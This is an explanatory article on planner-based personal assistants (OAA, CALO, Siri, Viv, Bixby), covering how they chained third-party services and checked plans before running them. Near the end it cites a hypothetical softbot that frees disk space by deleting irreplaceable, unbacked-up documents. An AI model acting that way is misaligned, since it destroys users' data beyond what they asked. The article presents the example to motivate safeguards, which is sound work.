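# Planner-based personal assistants that composed third-party services: their safeguards and what language-model agents can take from them

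## What were the planner-based assistants?

Planner-based personal assistants were programs that answered a request by planning a series of calls to services that other people had written, then making those calls. Researchers and start-ups built several of them between the early 1990s and the late 2010s. The main ones are the Open Agent Architecture (OAA), a framework from the Californian research institute SRI International; CALO, a large project that SRI led for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense; and Viv, a start-up's assistant that Samsung bought and made into the developer platform for its own assistant, Bixby. Siri, the most famous related assistant, grew out of CALO. The computer scientist Adam Cheyer worked on all four. In an interview for *Bixby Could Land in 500 Million Samsung Devices Annually* (2018), Cheyer described Viv as the product of 25 years of work,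 starting with a first digital assistant in 1993.

Planning was meant to let an assistant combine functions without a programmer joining them by hand. Cheyer gave an example in Scientific American's *Move Over, Siri The Next Generation of Virtual Assistants Is Almost Here*. Siri could tell a user where her sister lived and report the weather in Boston, but it could not report the weather where her sister lived, because no programmer had connected the two functions.

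Suppose instead that each service has a short machine-readable statement of its inputs and outputs, called a *service declaration*. The address book takes a person and returns a place, and the weather service takes a place and returns a forecast. A program called a *planner* can then search these declarations for a chain that starts from what it already has (the identity of the user's sister) and ends at what the user wants (a forecast). The chain is a *plan*, an explicit sequence or graph of actions that a person or another program can inspect before any of it runs. Nobody needs to have foreseen the combination, including the developers of the two services.

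When an assistant orders a dozen roses for the user's mother, another request that Viv's makers liked to demonstrate, money leaves an account and a florist sends out a van. A change that an action makes outside the assistant is called a *side effect*. Fetching a forecast has no side effects. Most of the safety questions about assistants concern side effects, since a wrong forecast usually does little harm, while a wrong payment may be hard to get back.

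The name for a service declaration varies by system. OAA's developers called it a "solvable", Bixby's call it an "action model", and developers of language-model assistants call it a "tool description".

### OAA and CALO

Philip Cohen, Cheyer and two colleagues presented OAA at an American artificial-intelligence symposium in March 1994. *The open agent architecture* (Martin, Cheyer and Moran, 1999) gave a fuller account after SRI had used the framework for several years. An "agent" in OAA was a separate program, perhaps on another computer and in another programming language, that did one job such as reading email or querying a database. According to SRI International's *Open Agent Architecture (OAA) Developer's Guide*, each agent registered its solvables with a broker, the *facilitator*, as soon as it connected. Any agent that wanted something done sent a goal to the facilitator, which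 passed all or parts of it to agents that had declared they could meet it. The requester did not have to know which agents those were, where they ran or how many took part. New agents could join a running system, and programmers could turn an old application into an agent by putting a thin layer of code around it.

By 1996 SRI had about fifteen research prototypes running on this framework (Cheyer, 1996, *Multi-agent systems at SRI International's Artificial Intelligence Center*). One was an office assistant that let people reach their calendar, databases and email from a telephone or a handheld computer. Another was a travel planner that let the user draw on a map while speaking. Users could also leave standing requests, such as "When an email arrives, send a notice" (SRI International, *How agents took computing to a new era*). An OAA system could handle this request because a mail agent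 could declare the arrival of a message as an event that other agents could watch for. OAA itself was a tool for programmers, and it remains important mostly because of what SRI built on it next.

DARPA (2003) announced the contract for CALO on 16 July of that year, with $22 million for the first phase of a five-year effort and subcontracts for twenty other institutions, among them Stanford, MIT and Boeing's research arm. The name stood for Cognitive Agent that Learns and Observes in DARPA's announcement and for Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes in most of what SRI wrote later. The acronym alluded to a Latin word for a soldier's servant. Bill Mark, CALO's principal investigator, recalled in Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010) that DARPA first wanted an assistant to help commanders and their staff manage information. The agency then steered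 the team towards office work, because researchers at some twenty universities all knew what an office was like and could try the software on themselves.

Histories of CALO usually say that it cost $150 million and had a staff of more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. These figures come from SRI International, which has not been consistent about what they cover. One version of its *Artificial intelligence* gives them for CALO alone, but another seems to give them for the Personalized Assistant that Learns, the whole DARPA programme that included CALO. That programme also paid for RADAR, a separate assistant at Carnegie Mellon University whose first phase cost $7 million. CALO therefore cost either $150 million or most of that amount.

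SRI International's *75 Years of Innovation* lists several functions that CALO's funding paid for: organising information, tracking tasks, scheduling, preparing documents and allocating resources, along with a meeting assistant that was also a test bed for speech recognition. For tasks with several steps, CALO used a *procedure library*, a store of recipes that each broke a task into smaller ones. In one sample scenario, a user asks to be registered for a conference. The assistant warns her that her travel budget will not cover the trip, suggests that she apply for a grant, and then starts paying the fee by her preferred method. The 2006 version changed calendars and sent email, but it only simulated purchases and conference registrations, which matters for any judgement of its safety. CALO remained a research system, and its early users were largely the people who were building it.

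### Siri, Viv and Bixby

Siri brought this line of work to the public. While CALO was running, Mark and Norman Winarsky of SRI were also studying why mobile phone companies earned so little from data services. They concluded that the services were too hard to use, and combined that finding with CALO's idea of an assistant. In 2007 SRI spun off Siri as a company, founded by Cheyer, Dag Kittlaus and Tom Gruber. It raised $24 million from investors, according to SRI International's *Siri*. Winarsky told Xconomy, though, that SRI had licensed only a small part of CALO's intellectual property to the new company.

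The Siri app came out on 4 February 2010, for a single model of iPhone. In *Siri Is a Serious Virtual Assistant for Your iPhone*, Boulton (2010) describes watching Kittlaus say to it, "Find a fancy French restaurant for two people tomorrow night in San Francisco." Siri turned the speech into text, queried the reservation service OpenTable for free tables and showed Kittlaus a restaurant, which he could book with one click. When he left out the size of the party, Siri prompted him for it before going on. The first version worked with 35 to 40 services, including one for ordering taxis, and could use many of them for a single answer. In a 2010 demonstration described by HuffPost, Siri answered a request for a romantic Italian restaurant near Gruber's office by combining facts from eight sources, including Yelp and Google Maps. *Intelligent UI*, an account of the design on Gruber's website,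 calls this "service orchestration".

News that Apple had bought the company broke on 28 April 2010, less than three months after the app's release, and Apple built Siri into the iPhone 4S in October 2011. Siri fits awkwardly among the planner-based assistants. It combined third-party services and reached far more people than OAA or CALO did, but if Cheyer's remark about the sister in Boston is a fair guide, it combined those services only in ways a programmer had specified beforehand. The remark may understate what the original app could do, because Cheyer was promoting a rival product and describing Siri after Apple had owned it for several years.

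The rival product was Viv, from Viv Labs, which Siri veterans Kittlaus, Cheyer and Chris Brigham founded in 2012 (*Samsung buys AI firm founded by Siri creators*, 2016). They wanted it to combine services that nobody had combined before and to let outside developers add new ones. Kittlaus first demonstrated it publicly on 9 May 2016, at a technology conference in New York. Darrow (2016), in *The Makers of Siri Just Previewed 'Viv' and It's Scary Smart*, reported two requests that show what was new. One asked whether it would be warmer than 70 degrees near the Golden Gate Bridge after five o'clock the next day. Kittlaus told the audience that Viv had generated a 44-step program to answer it in ten milliseconds. The other was "Send Adam 20 bucks for the drinks last night." Viv identified Adam and paid him through Venmo, a money-transfer service.

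Both reports are based on a stage demonstration by Kittlaus, the company's chief executive, and the 44 steps are his count. Still, they establish that Viv's makers intended it from the start to cause side effects involving real money. In an earlier private demonstration, Viv offered a ranked list of flights or bouquets, and Kittlaus needed one more tap to buy.

Samsung bought the company before Viv reached the public, announcing the agreement on 6 October 2016 (Samsung, 2016). It went on to sell two different assistants under the name Bixby. The first appeared on the Galaxy S8 phone in 2017 and came from an older Samsung project, not from Viv. On 18 October 2017, Samsung announced a replacement that it described as integrated with Viv's technology, along with a private test for selected developers (*Bixby 2.0*, 2017). The new version reached ordinary users with the Galaxy Note 9 in August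 2018. On 7 November 2018, Samsung unveiled tools that let developers at large add services to it (*SDC 2018*, 2018). Below, "Bixby" means this second, Viv-based assistant.

The attraction for developers was much the same as in the example of the sister. They would describe their service as *concepts* (typed kinds of data, such as a place or a price) and *actions* (typed operations that turn some concepts into another), and Bixby would generate the program that connected them. Samsung called this technique Dynamic Program Generation. At the launch, Cheyer contrasted it with the neural networks that had come to dominate the field in the previous decade. He said developers could train those by giving them examples, but a human could not really see how the machine arrived at its answer.

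### The agents that came after

The assistants that have since displaced this design use the kind of technology Cheyer was worried about. A *language-model agent* is a system in which a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, chooses which services to call. The developer gives the model the user's request and a list of tool descriptions, most of them in ordinary prose. The model produces structured text that names a tool and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software reads that text, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's *context*, the running text from which the model works. The model then produces another call, or several at once, and the loop repeats until it writes a final answer. For the request about the sister, the model would first call the address book. Once "Boston" was in its context, it would call the weather service. Many agents first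 write out the steps they intend to take, but the basic loop doesn't make them follow those steps. The text a tool returns can also change what the model does next, no matter who wrote it.

The older and newer systems thus face the same problem of how to let software act for someone through services that neither the user nor the software's maker controls. The payment to Adam illustrates most of the difficulty. Before any money moves, somebody might want to check that the plan pays the right Adam, that the amount is twenty dollars and not two hundred, and that there are no steps the user didn't ask for. Even a correct plan may need permission, since the user may be happy to let an assistant look up Adam's account but not to let it pay anyone without asking. The payment may also fail. Worse, the connection may drop just after the request goes out, so that the assistant cannot tell whether Adam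 has been paid and risks paying him twice if it tries again.

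## How did they turn a request into a series of service calls?

OAA, CALO and Viv turned requests into service calls in different ways, which are easiest to compare on a single request: "Book dinner for four near my hotel on Thursday and email Dana the details." This request is invented for illustration, as are the dinner services and steps described below. To carry it out, an assistant has to find out where the user is staying on Thursday, pick a restaurant nearby, book a table, look up Dana's email address and send the message. Each step may use a different company's service. The order matters because the restaurant search needs the hotel's location and the email needs the booking details.

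### OAA: matching goals to services

The solvables that agents registered with the facilitator had a fixed form, which SRI International illustrates in its developer's guide with a simple mail agent. The solvable for sending a message contains this line:

`send(mail, ToPerson, Msg)`

SRI called such a line a *goal template*. It follows the notation of Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The name in front, `send`, identifies the kind of goal, and the brackets hold its arguments. An argument that begins with a small letter, like `mail`, is a constant and stands only for itself, while one that begins with a capital, like `ToPerson`, is a variable to fill in later. The rest of the solvable held a few simple permissions, along with settings such as which piece of the agent's code to run. The facilitator ignored both when looking for a match.

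Solvables could also describe stored facts, such as the number of the latest message. Programmers requested both facts and actions as goals to solve, using the same library call to look up a phone number or send a message.

Users could make requests in English instead of Prolog. *Extensible software-based architecture for communication and cooperation within and between communities*, a patent on OAA by Cheyer, Martin and colleagues, describes how SRI's office assistant handled one such request. The facilitator passed the sentence to a natural-language agent, which translated it into goals. If that agent had no entry for a word, it queried the other agents. The agent that ran the user's screen supplied a name for "me", and the calendar agent supplied a meaning for "schedule". Every agent could register its own words, so adding a calendar agent to a running system let users ask about their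 schedules without changing the language software.

For the dinner request, the translation might look like this:

```
hotel(user, thursday, Hotel),
restaurant_near(Hotel, Restaurant),
book_table(Restaurant, 4, thursday, Booking),
send(mail, dana, Booking)
```

This is a *compound goal*, a goal made up of several smaller ones. The commas mean "and". OAA also borrowed Prolog's semicolon for "or" and its arrow for conditional steps. A variable that appears twice must have the same value in both places, so once an agent has found the hotel, that hotel is used in the restaurant search.

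To find an agent for each part, the facilitator used *unification*, Prolog's test of whether two expressions can be made identical by filling in their variables. For example, once the first three parts are done and `Booking` stands for a particular reservation, `booking_27`, the last part of the goal is `send(mail, dana, booking_27)`. The mail agent's template is `send(mail, ToPerson, Msg)`. Replacing `ToPerson` with `dana` and `Msg` with `booking_27` makes the two identical, so the facilitator sends the filled-in goal to the mail agent.

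The goal `send(fax, dana, booking_27)` would not match that template, because `fax` and `mail` are different constants. `email(dana, booking_27)` would not match either, although a person can see what it means. Unification compares symbols, so it only works if the people who write requests and the people who write services use the same names and argument order.

For a compound goal, the facilitator built what Cheyer and colleagues call a "goal satisfaction plan". The facilitator split the goal, chose agents for each part and combined the results. The requester could attach advice, such as a time limit, a maximum number of answers or the address of a particular agent.

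Without such advice, the facilitator sent each part to every agent whose template matched, waited for all of them and returned their answers together. This works well for questions, since two restaurant guides will probably find more places near the hotel than one, but it is risky for bookings because two reservation agents might each book a table. A requester could avoid this with a setting called `strategy(action)`, which made the facilitator try one agent at a time and stop at the first success. Cheyer and colleagues mention duplicate faxes as an example of what they wanted to prevent.

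Each agent could rate the quality of its own service from 0 to 10. This rating was called *utility* and defaulted to 5, and the facilitator tried the highest-rated agents first. For a booking under `strategy(action)`, the highest-rated agent might be the only one to receive the job.

Self-rating is a weak basis for choosing between competitors, since two commercial reservation services would both have a reason to rate themselves 10. It probably did little harm in SRI's prototypes, where the people who wrote the agents wanted the whole system to work. SRI provided a partial remedy in *meta-agents*, which advised the facilitator and could reorder the candidates, for example by the user's preferences. But somebody had to write such a meta-agent, and without one the facilitator used the ratings it had received.

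The facilitator's plan could also leave out many of the steps. The developer's guide describes a notification agent that accepts a single goal, such as telling Adam Cheyer that a meeting is at three o'clock. The agent might query a calendar agent for his whereabouts and a database agent for his phone number, then use a telephone agent to call him. The call also requires a text-to-speech agent to turn the message into sound. These steps are hidden from the program that made the original request. A series of calls in OAA could be spread over the code of several agents, with no complete list of steps anywhere before the work began. Programmers could at least label the first request, and the OAA library then copied that label onto every later request that followed from it.

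The facilitator also did not derive the four goals from the dinner request. The natural-language agent, or a programmer, had to supply them. If the translation had left out the hotel, unification could not have added it. One reason OAA could not easily have done more, given in the developer's guide, is that a goal template doesn't show which arguments are inputs and which are outputs. A caller must supply `ToPerson` to send a message, but `last_message(MessageNum)` returns the number. Programmers had to learn the difference from comments or the meaning of the words. Without that information, a program cannot search for a chain in which one service's output becomes the next one's input. OAA is therefore the loosest fit for the name "planner-based". A meta-agent could add planning for a particular subject, but OAA's core routed goals that came from elsewhere.

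### CALO: choosing from a library of recipes

CALO got its steps from the procedure library, and SPARK, the SRI Procedural Agent Realization Kit, carried them out. *The SPARK Agent Framework* (Morley and Myers, 2004) describes SPARK as an attempt to combine a precise formal definition with the features large applications need, and reports that it was already running an assistant for an office manager.

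SPARK combined two older ideas. A *belief-desire-intention agent* is a program that stores statements about the current state of the world (its beliefs), the goals it has to meet (its desires) and the plans it has started on (its intentions). It repeatedly updates its beliefs with what has just happened, picks stored plans that suit the situation and carries out the next step.

The other idea is the *hierarchical task network*, which describes a job as tasks, with predefined ways of splitting up the larger ones. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) calls these predefined ways *methods*. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) defines the process as a planner repeatedly replacing large tasks with smaller ones until all that remains is actions a machine can execute directly.

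A SPARK procedure has up to three parts. The *cue* is the event that calls for the procedure, usually a request for a certain task. An optional *precondition* is a statement that must be true before the procedure may run. The *body* contains the subtasks, which can run in sequence or in parallel, repeat, or depend on a test.

*Continuous Refinement of Agent Resource Estimates* (Morley, Myers and Yorke-Smith, 2006) includes extracts from a procedure for arranging a group visit. SPARK first looks for possible dates and, in parallel, asks which colleagues are interested. It then schedules the day. If the visitors need clearance, it marks the schedule as internal and applies for the clearance. Finally, it informs everyone, publicises the seminar and arranges catering, again in parallel. The catering task has three alternative procedures, of which SPARK needs only one: an external caterer, an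 internal caterer or a brown-bag lunch.

A procedure for the dinner request could take the same form:

```
Cue:           arrange a dinner (party size, day, person to inform)
Precondition:  the user has a hotel booking for that day
Body:          1. look up the hotel
               2. choose a restaurant near it
               3. book a table
               4. in parallel: email the details to the person
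                  and add the dinner to the calendar
```

In the 2006 version of CALO, users gave the assistant a task by picking it from a menu, or by typing a short description and choosing from a list of tasks with matching keywords, so the user probably would not have started this request by saying the full sentence. Once the task was chosen, the blanks in the cue (four people, Thursday, Dana) would need values.

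Suppose the library has two procedures for booking a table. One uses a reservation website and has the precondition that the restaurant is on it. The other emails the restaurant. A conventional hierarchical planner would choose one before running anything. SPARK made this kind of choice when it reached the task. By then it would know which restaurant it was dealing with. Morley and colleagues could still lay out in advance a tree of all the ways a task might unfold, and they used it to estimate the task's cost.

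Leaving the choice until later helped the assistant react to events. SPARK repeatedly observed, decided and acted, and a change in its beliefs could trigger a procedure just as a request could. If an email arrived on Wednesday moving the user to another hotel, a procedure could start looking for another restaurant, provided someone had written one for that situation.

The library also contained procedures that CALO had learned partly or completely, according to McGuinness, Glass and colleagues in *Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants That Learn*. Their main example is the simple task of buying a laptop. The assistant gets quotes from three different sources, has a representative of the approving organisation sign a form, and sends a requisition to the purchasing department. The condition that ends one subtask is typically the precondition of the next, so the requisition has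 to wait for the signature.

A recipe can also hold an organisation's own rules, which a bare description of services cannot. In the laptop example, the order must specify which laptop to buy, but the purchasing service could accept it after one quote or three. The three-quote rule comes from the organisation, and someone who knows the organisation can write it into the recipe. The dinner recipe could similarly require a client's assistant to approve the restaurant before the booking. The drawback is that when no recipe in the library fits the request, SPARK has nothing to expand, even if every service the task needs is available.

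### Viv: searching for a chain of types

Viv's makers wanted it to handle requests without a recipe for each kind. The patent *Dynamically evolving cognitive architecture system based on training by third-party developers* (Gabel, Brigham and Cheyer, 2017) describes the method its inventors had in mind, but doesn't prove that the product did all of it. *Bixby Modeling*, an undated introduction for developers, confirms the central parts for the system that Samsung released.

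Viv first turned the user's words into an *intent*, which consists of the values the user supplied and a goal, the one concept the user wants. In an example from Gabel and colleagues, the goal is a phone call, and the known values are the business category "pharmacy", the business name "CVS" and a postal code. Everything in the intent has a type, so the planner doesn't have to work out whether a string of digits is a postal code or a price.

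Developers taught Viv to make this translation by marking up sample sentences. *Bixby Modeling* gives the example "Book a space resort with zero gravity for 2 astronauts", for a fictional travel service. The developer marks "zero gravity" as a search criterion and "2" as the number of astronauts, then names the action of committing an order as the goal. From many such examples, a statistical program learned to interpret sentences that no developer had marked up, and it gave each interpretation a confidence score. Viv's front end was therefore fallible in the same way as other machine-learning systems of its time. Once it had an interpretation, Viv found a plan by searching over declarations.

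The planner also helped interpret requests. If Viv could find a sensible plan for one reading of a sentence, it raised that reading's score. Gabel and colleagues give "Find wine recommendations for United Airlines" as an example of a nonsense request, because no series of actions leads from an airline to a wine. They suggest that Viv might try several readings of an ambiguous request on real services. It could then learn, for example, that "the Rosewood" is a restaurant in the user's area and not a hotel.

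Once it had an intent, the planner looked for actions that would connect the known values to the goal. It could work in either direction, but the patent mainly describes working backwards from the goal. In its example, a user asks which wine goes with chicken parmesan, and no service answers this directly. The planner starts from the wanted concept, a wine recommendation. One action produces wine recommendations but requires a food category as input. Another produces a food category from a list of ingredients, and a third produces the ingredients from the name of a dish. The search ends there because the user has supplied the name of a dish. Viv then runs the actions in forward order, from chicken parmesan to its ingredients (chicken, cheese and tomato sauce), to the category of chicken-based pasta dishes, to a particular red wine. Each action may have come from a different developer.

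For the dinner request, the goal could be a sent email, because the email needs the booking and the search will therefore bring the booking in. The email action needs an address and a text. An address comes from looking up Dana. The text comes from a booking, which needs a restaurant, a party size and a time, and so on back to the user and the date. The finished chain, in the order in which it would run, looks like this:

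| Known or already found | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| User, Thursday | Find hotel stay | Hotel |
| Hotel | Get location | Place |
| Place | Find restaurants | Restaurant |
| Restaurant, four people, Thursday, time | Book table | Booking |
| Booking | Write summary | Message text |
| Dana | Look up contact | Email address |
| Message text, email address | Send email | Sent email |

Looking up Dana's address does not depend on any other action, so it could run at any point before the last step. The plan is a *directed acyclic graph*, in which results pass from one action to another and no path leads back to where it started, so there is always an order in which the actions can run. The phrase "near my hotel" accounts for the first three rows. Gabel and colleagues describe how such phrases produce a plan within the plan. To find parking near the White House, for example, Viv would locate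 the White House, create a search radius and then look for parking inside it.

The dinner plan is still missing a time, because the user didn't give one. *Bixby Modeling* explains that developers could handle a missing input by declaring a default, such as the user's current location for a weather report, or by having Bixby prompt for the value. Bixby could also preselect a value from earlier bookings and let the user change it. The restaurant search may also return a dozen restaurants, while the booking action takes only one. Developers could write rules that chose one without asking the user. Viv could also show a list, as it did with the bouquets for Kittlaus's mother. Android Authority's *The creator of Siri showcases Viv, an impressive AI personal assistant* (2016) reports that once he had chosen, Viv took her address from his contacts and filled in the billing information.

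Usually many chains will work. If each of the seven rows in the table could be filled by any of three actions with the same inputs and results, there would be 3⁷ = 2,187 plans. Viv's planner therefore had to rank them. The first claim in a separate patent application, *Dynamically evolving cognitive architecture system planning*, covers making two plans from the same intent and choosing between them by the cost, quality or number of their actions. Gabel and colleagues add another criterion, the confidence score of the marked-up language behind the plan. Cost could mean time, the price of calling a service, or a poor fit with the user's preferences. The simplest ranking picked the plan with the fewest steps.

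Gabel and colleagues require a plan to connect every value in the intent to the goal. Without this rule, the planner's preference for short plans could lead it to drop the hotel and search near the user's current location, which would save two steps but might produce a dinner in the wrong city. The rule doesn't help if the language component fails to pick out "my hotel" when it translates the request, because nothing then requires the planner to include it.

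Several companies' services could perform the same action, so a separate scheduler chose among them by balancing cost and quality. Viv's design included records of how often each service had succeeded or failed and how long it took. These records gave Viv evidence that OAA's self-declared ratings lacked, at least for services people had already used.

Viv's main demonstration of this kind of search was the 44-step program for the Golden Gate Bridge question. Android Authority reports that the program identified the bridge as a point of interest and worked out which day "the day after tomorrow" was. Kittlaus's claim of ten milliseconds covered only writing the program. That is plausible because a planner can search declarations in its own memory without waiting for any outside service. The number of steps is harder to interpret, but many of the 44 were probably small conversions of dates,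 places and units, since a person might split the question into five or six steps.

### What each system fixed in advance

All three systems needed people to prepare something before the first user spoke. In OAA, it was mainly the vocabulary, meaning the names of the goals and the order of their arguments. In CALO it was the recipes, and in Viv it was the types.

OAA and CALO would handle a new service differently, such as one that reports whether a restaurant has step-free access. In OAA, an agent for the service could join a running system and register its own words, and users could ask about access straight away. But a request for dinner would use the service only if the translation of that request included a goal with exactly the right name. CALO would not use the service until a person or one of its learning components added a step to a procedure. After that, every dinner planned with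 the procedure would include the check at the same point.

In Viv, a developer would declare an action that takes a restaurant and returns information about its accessibility. The planner could then use it in combinations the developer hadn't thought of, such as finding accessible restaurants near a hotel and emailing the list to Dana. This worked only if the developer used the same restaurant concept as everyone else. If the developer created a separate "dining venue" concept, the planner couldn't combine the new service with existing restaurant services until somebody declared an action to convert one concept into the other. Viv therefore replaced much of the work of integrating each combination of services with the work of agreeing on shared concepts.

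Types also leave out much of what a recipe records. The types "restaurant" and "booking" are enough to join two services, but they don't express the rule that a client's assistant must approve the restaurant first. Gabel and colleagues kept recipes in Viv by letting developers who wanted a particular series of actions group them into one larger action.

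## What could be checked before a plan ran?

When an assistant writes out a plan before running it, another program can look for mistakes before they do any harm. For the dinner request, the program could confirm that a service exists for every step and that the booking step will receive a restaurant. It could not determine whether the restaurant is any good, or whether the user has two friends called Dana. Viv and Bixby had the most checks on individual steps, while CALO's main check covered the money, time and other resources that a whole task would use, and OAA checked very little.

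### Does each step make sense?

The simplest check is that every step is a declared action. Viv's planner built plans only from declared actions, so a plan never contained an unregistered service. CALO's procedures likewise ended in actions that the software could execute directly. In OAA, programmers could run a similar check themselves. SRI International describes a goal called `can_solve`, which a program could send to the facilitator to get the addresses of all agents whose solvables matched another goal. A programmer could have checked the four dinner goals this way before booking anything. An empty answer for the email goal would have shown that no agent could email Dana about the dinner. A match did not guarantee success, since the matching agent might depend on other agents that were not running.

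Viv and Bixby also checked that each action's inputs were of the right type. The booking action in the dinner plan takes a restaurant, so the planner would never have passed it a hotel or the text of a message. Another Viv patent filing, *Dynamically Evolving Cognitive Architecture System Based on Third-Party Developers*, claims plans that chain different developers' actions in this way. The check therefore covered connections between companies that might never have dealt with each other, which were the least likely to have been tested.

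OAA had no equivalent for the arguments of a goal. Suppose a programmer puts two of them in the wrong order:

`send(mail, booking_27, dana)`

The mail agent's template is `send(mail, ToPerson, Msg)`. Unification would match this template with a request to deliver the message "dana" to a restaurant booking, and the facilitator would send that request to the mail agent because it does not interpret the name `ToPerson`.

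Type checking catches a swap like this only if the two values have different types. If a hotel booking's arrival and departure are both typed as dates, a planner could exchange them. Type checking would also miss a wrong amount or the wrong Adam in the payment to Adam, because $200 has the same type as $20 and every Adam in the user's contacts is a person. Developers could declare narrower types, such as separate concepts for arrival dates and departure dates, but that made their service harder to combine with services that used plain dates.

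Bixby's developers also declared which inputs an action needed and whether each could take more than one value. Jovo's *Samsung Bixby Platform Integration*, a guide for voice-app developers, explains that Bixby matched the values in the user's request to these inputs by type. It could therefore detect that the dinner booking still lacked a time.

Bixby could not complete this check before the plan started. The planner could establish in advance that the search step would supply the booking step with restaurants, but not that it would supply exactly one, because that depended on how many the search found. According to Samsung's documentation, Bixby evaluates the inputs listed for collection in order before the action executes, which may be well after the plan's first steps have run. This did no harm in the dinner plan, where the earlier steps only looked things up. In a plan that paid for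 a flight before looking for a hotel, the check could fail after the flight had been paid for.

Developers could add their own tests to an input, which Bixby called validation. A restaurant might refuse parties of more than twelve, or dates in the past. If a value failed the test, Bixby could ask the user for another without calling the restaurant's service. The tests covered only the problems developers anticipated, and developers had more reason to think about their own service than about the user's intentions. A money-transfer company would reject a payment above its limit, but it couldn't tell when a user had entered $200 instead of $20 by mistake.

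Finally, Bixby labelled side effects. Each action had a category, separate from its input and output types, that described the kind of work it did. For instance, an action that looked up restaurants was a Search, while one that placed an order committed a transaction. The categories therefore showed, before the dinner plan ran, that booking the table would have side effects and finding the hotel would not. Bixby used them in deciding when to ask for confirmation.

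OAA's nearest equivalent was the division of solvables into stored data and procedures, but this did not separate harmless requests from risky ones. In SRI International's sample mail agent, for example, fetching a message and sending one are both procedures with the same permissions.

### Can the user afford the task?

CALO was built to detect when a task would cost more than the user had, so the assistant in the conference scenario could warn its user about her travel budget. This check was difficult because SPARK didn't choose between procedures until it reached each step, which left no single plan whose prices a program could add up.

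Morley and colleagues dealt with this by calculating lower and upper limits on a task's cost that covered every way the task might go. In their tree of possible procedures and subtasks, each branch ended at a task for which somebody had declared these limits. SPARK then worked back up the tree. If all the subtasks in a group had to happen, it added up their lower limits and, separately, their upper limits. If only one of several procedures would run, it took the smallest lower limit and the largest upper limit.

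Take an invented trip to a conference. Registration costs $200, the flight will cost between $400 and $800, and the hotel between $300 and $600. The whole trip therefore costs between $900 and $1,600. What the assistant can conclude depends on the budget:

| Budget | Conclusion before the task starts |
|---|---|
| $800 | The trip is impossible, whichever flight and hotel the assistant chooses |
| $1,200 | The trip may or may not be affordable |
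| $2,000 | The trip is affordable, whichever flight and hotel the assistant chooses |

If the user has $800, the assistant can say that more money is needed before it spends any, and if the user has $2,000, it can start. Deciding whether $1,200 is enough takes more information, and SPARK narrowed its ranges as information arrived. Suppose the user agrees to consider only budget airlines, with fares from $400 to $550. The range for the trip is now $900 to $1,350, which is still too wide to show whether $1,200 will cover it. Then a hotel quotes a firm price of $450. The range shrinks to $1,050 to $1,200, and the trip fits the budget.

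In Morley and colleagues' example of a group visit, security clearance costs 100 plus 50 for each visitor. Until the number of visitors is known, SPARK can only use a general range of 100 to 500. With four visitors, the cost is 300. Catering costs between 20 and 1,000, because SPARK has not yet chosen among two caterers and a brown-bag lunch. Other steps add a fixed 100, so the visit will cost between 420 and 1,400. If SPARK then chooses the external caterer, whose lower limit is 120, the visit will cost at least 520.

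The same method worked for hours of work and for things that a task borrows and gives back, such as a meeting room or a software licence. Borrowed things have to be counted differently, because two steps that each need a licence can share one if they run one after the other but need two if they run at the same time.

Morley and colleagues proved that a task's real cost will fall inside the calculated range if every basic action stays within its declared limits and nothing fails. They gave a flight that costs more than expected as an example of a minor failure, and assumed that the assistant would keep some money in reserve for such cases. A user with exactly $1,600 for the trip above would have had no reserve, so the guarantee would have held only if nothing went wrong. If a procedure repeats a step, such as sending reminders until somebody replies, SPARK cannot put an upper limit on the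 cost without a limit on how long the repetition might last.

The check was fast enough for everyday use, taking a few hundred milliseconds to build the tree and calculate the first ranges. SRI applied the method to equipment purchases and conference travel as well as group visits. Morley and colleagues had not yet measured whether the check helped users, and wrote that a meaningful evaluation would need data from longer use.

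### Checking a change to a procedure

CALO's users could also change its procedures, where a mistake would affect every later task that used the procedure, not just one plan. They described these changes to a tool called Tailor in short sentences such as "Prepay with my credit card when the fee is less than $500."

Tailor first worked out which existing action the sentence referred to. It then searched for expressions in CALO's vocabulary that could match phrases like "the fee", and for details the user had left out. This could produce several candidate changes. Tailor simulated one or more to see how they would affect the rest of the plan, then asked the user to confirm the most promising ones.

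The simulation could reveal that a change interfered with a later step, such as a request for reimbursement that assumed the company had paid. If two readings of "the fee" both produced a working procedure, the simulation could not determine which one the user meant, so the user had to choose. In tests, people added and reordered steps and changed conditions without knowing how CALO stored its procedures. This shows that the tool was usable, but not how often users confirmed a wrong change.

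### Forbidding a plan to do damage

A plan can pass all of these checks and still do serious harm. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives the hypothetical example of a "softbot", or software robot, told to bring a disk below 90 percent full. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up. Every step is a valid action with valid inputs, and the plan achieves the goal, but the user never mentioned that the documents mattered.

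Weld and Etzioni were working on planners that know what each action changes. They proposed giving such a planner standing constraints that apply to every request. The first kind, `dont-disturb`, forbids any step from making a particular condition false. This one protects documents without a backup:

`dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))`

The condition, where ∨ means "or", is that every file `f` is on a backup tape or still exists as a file. The planner may therefore delete a file only if it is on tape, since deleting any other file would make both halves of the condition false.

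The exact definition compares the starting state, W₀, with the state after each step j, Wⱼ. For every file and every step, if the condition is true in W₀, it must also be true in Wⱼ. An agent is therefore responsible only for new damage. If a user forbids making certain private files readable to others, and one of them is already readable, the agent does not have to fix it. A user also cannot write constraints that contradict each other, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them.

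Whenever the planner considers adding an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. If it finds a possible violation, it has four options:

- **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new damage and the planner can add it.
- **Confront.** Some effects happen only under certain conditions. If an email goes to a whole department only when "reply to all" is on, the planner can add a step that turns it off first.
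- **Evade.** The planner can add a step that makes the effect harmless, such as copying a document to tape before deleting it.
- **Refuse.** The planner gives up on the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

For the disk, Weld and Etzioni show that the planner can use only the last two options: backing the document up or leaving it alone. It cannot disavow the deletion, because the document exists at the start, and it cannot confront it, because deleting a file removes it unconditionally. If the planner can find no safe plan, it must refuse the user's request.

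The second, weaker kind of constraint, `restore`, lets a plan disturb a condition as long as the condition is true again at the end. For example, an agent may uncompress mail files to search them, but it must compress them again afterwards. A user's request takes priority over `restore` but not over `dont-disturb`. Weld and Etzioni reasoned that a user who asks for something probably accepts a little mess, but not the loss of her documents.

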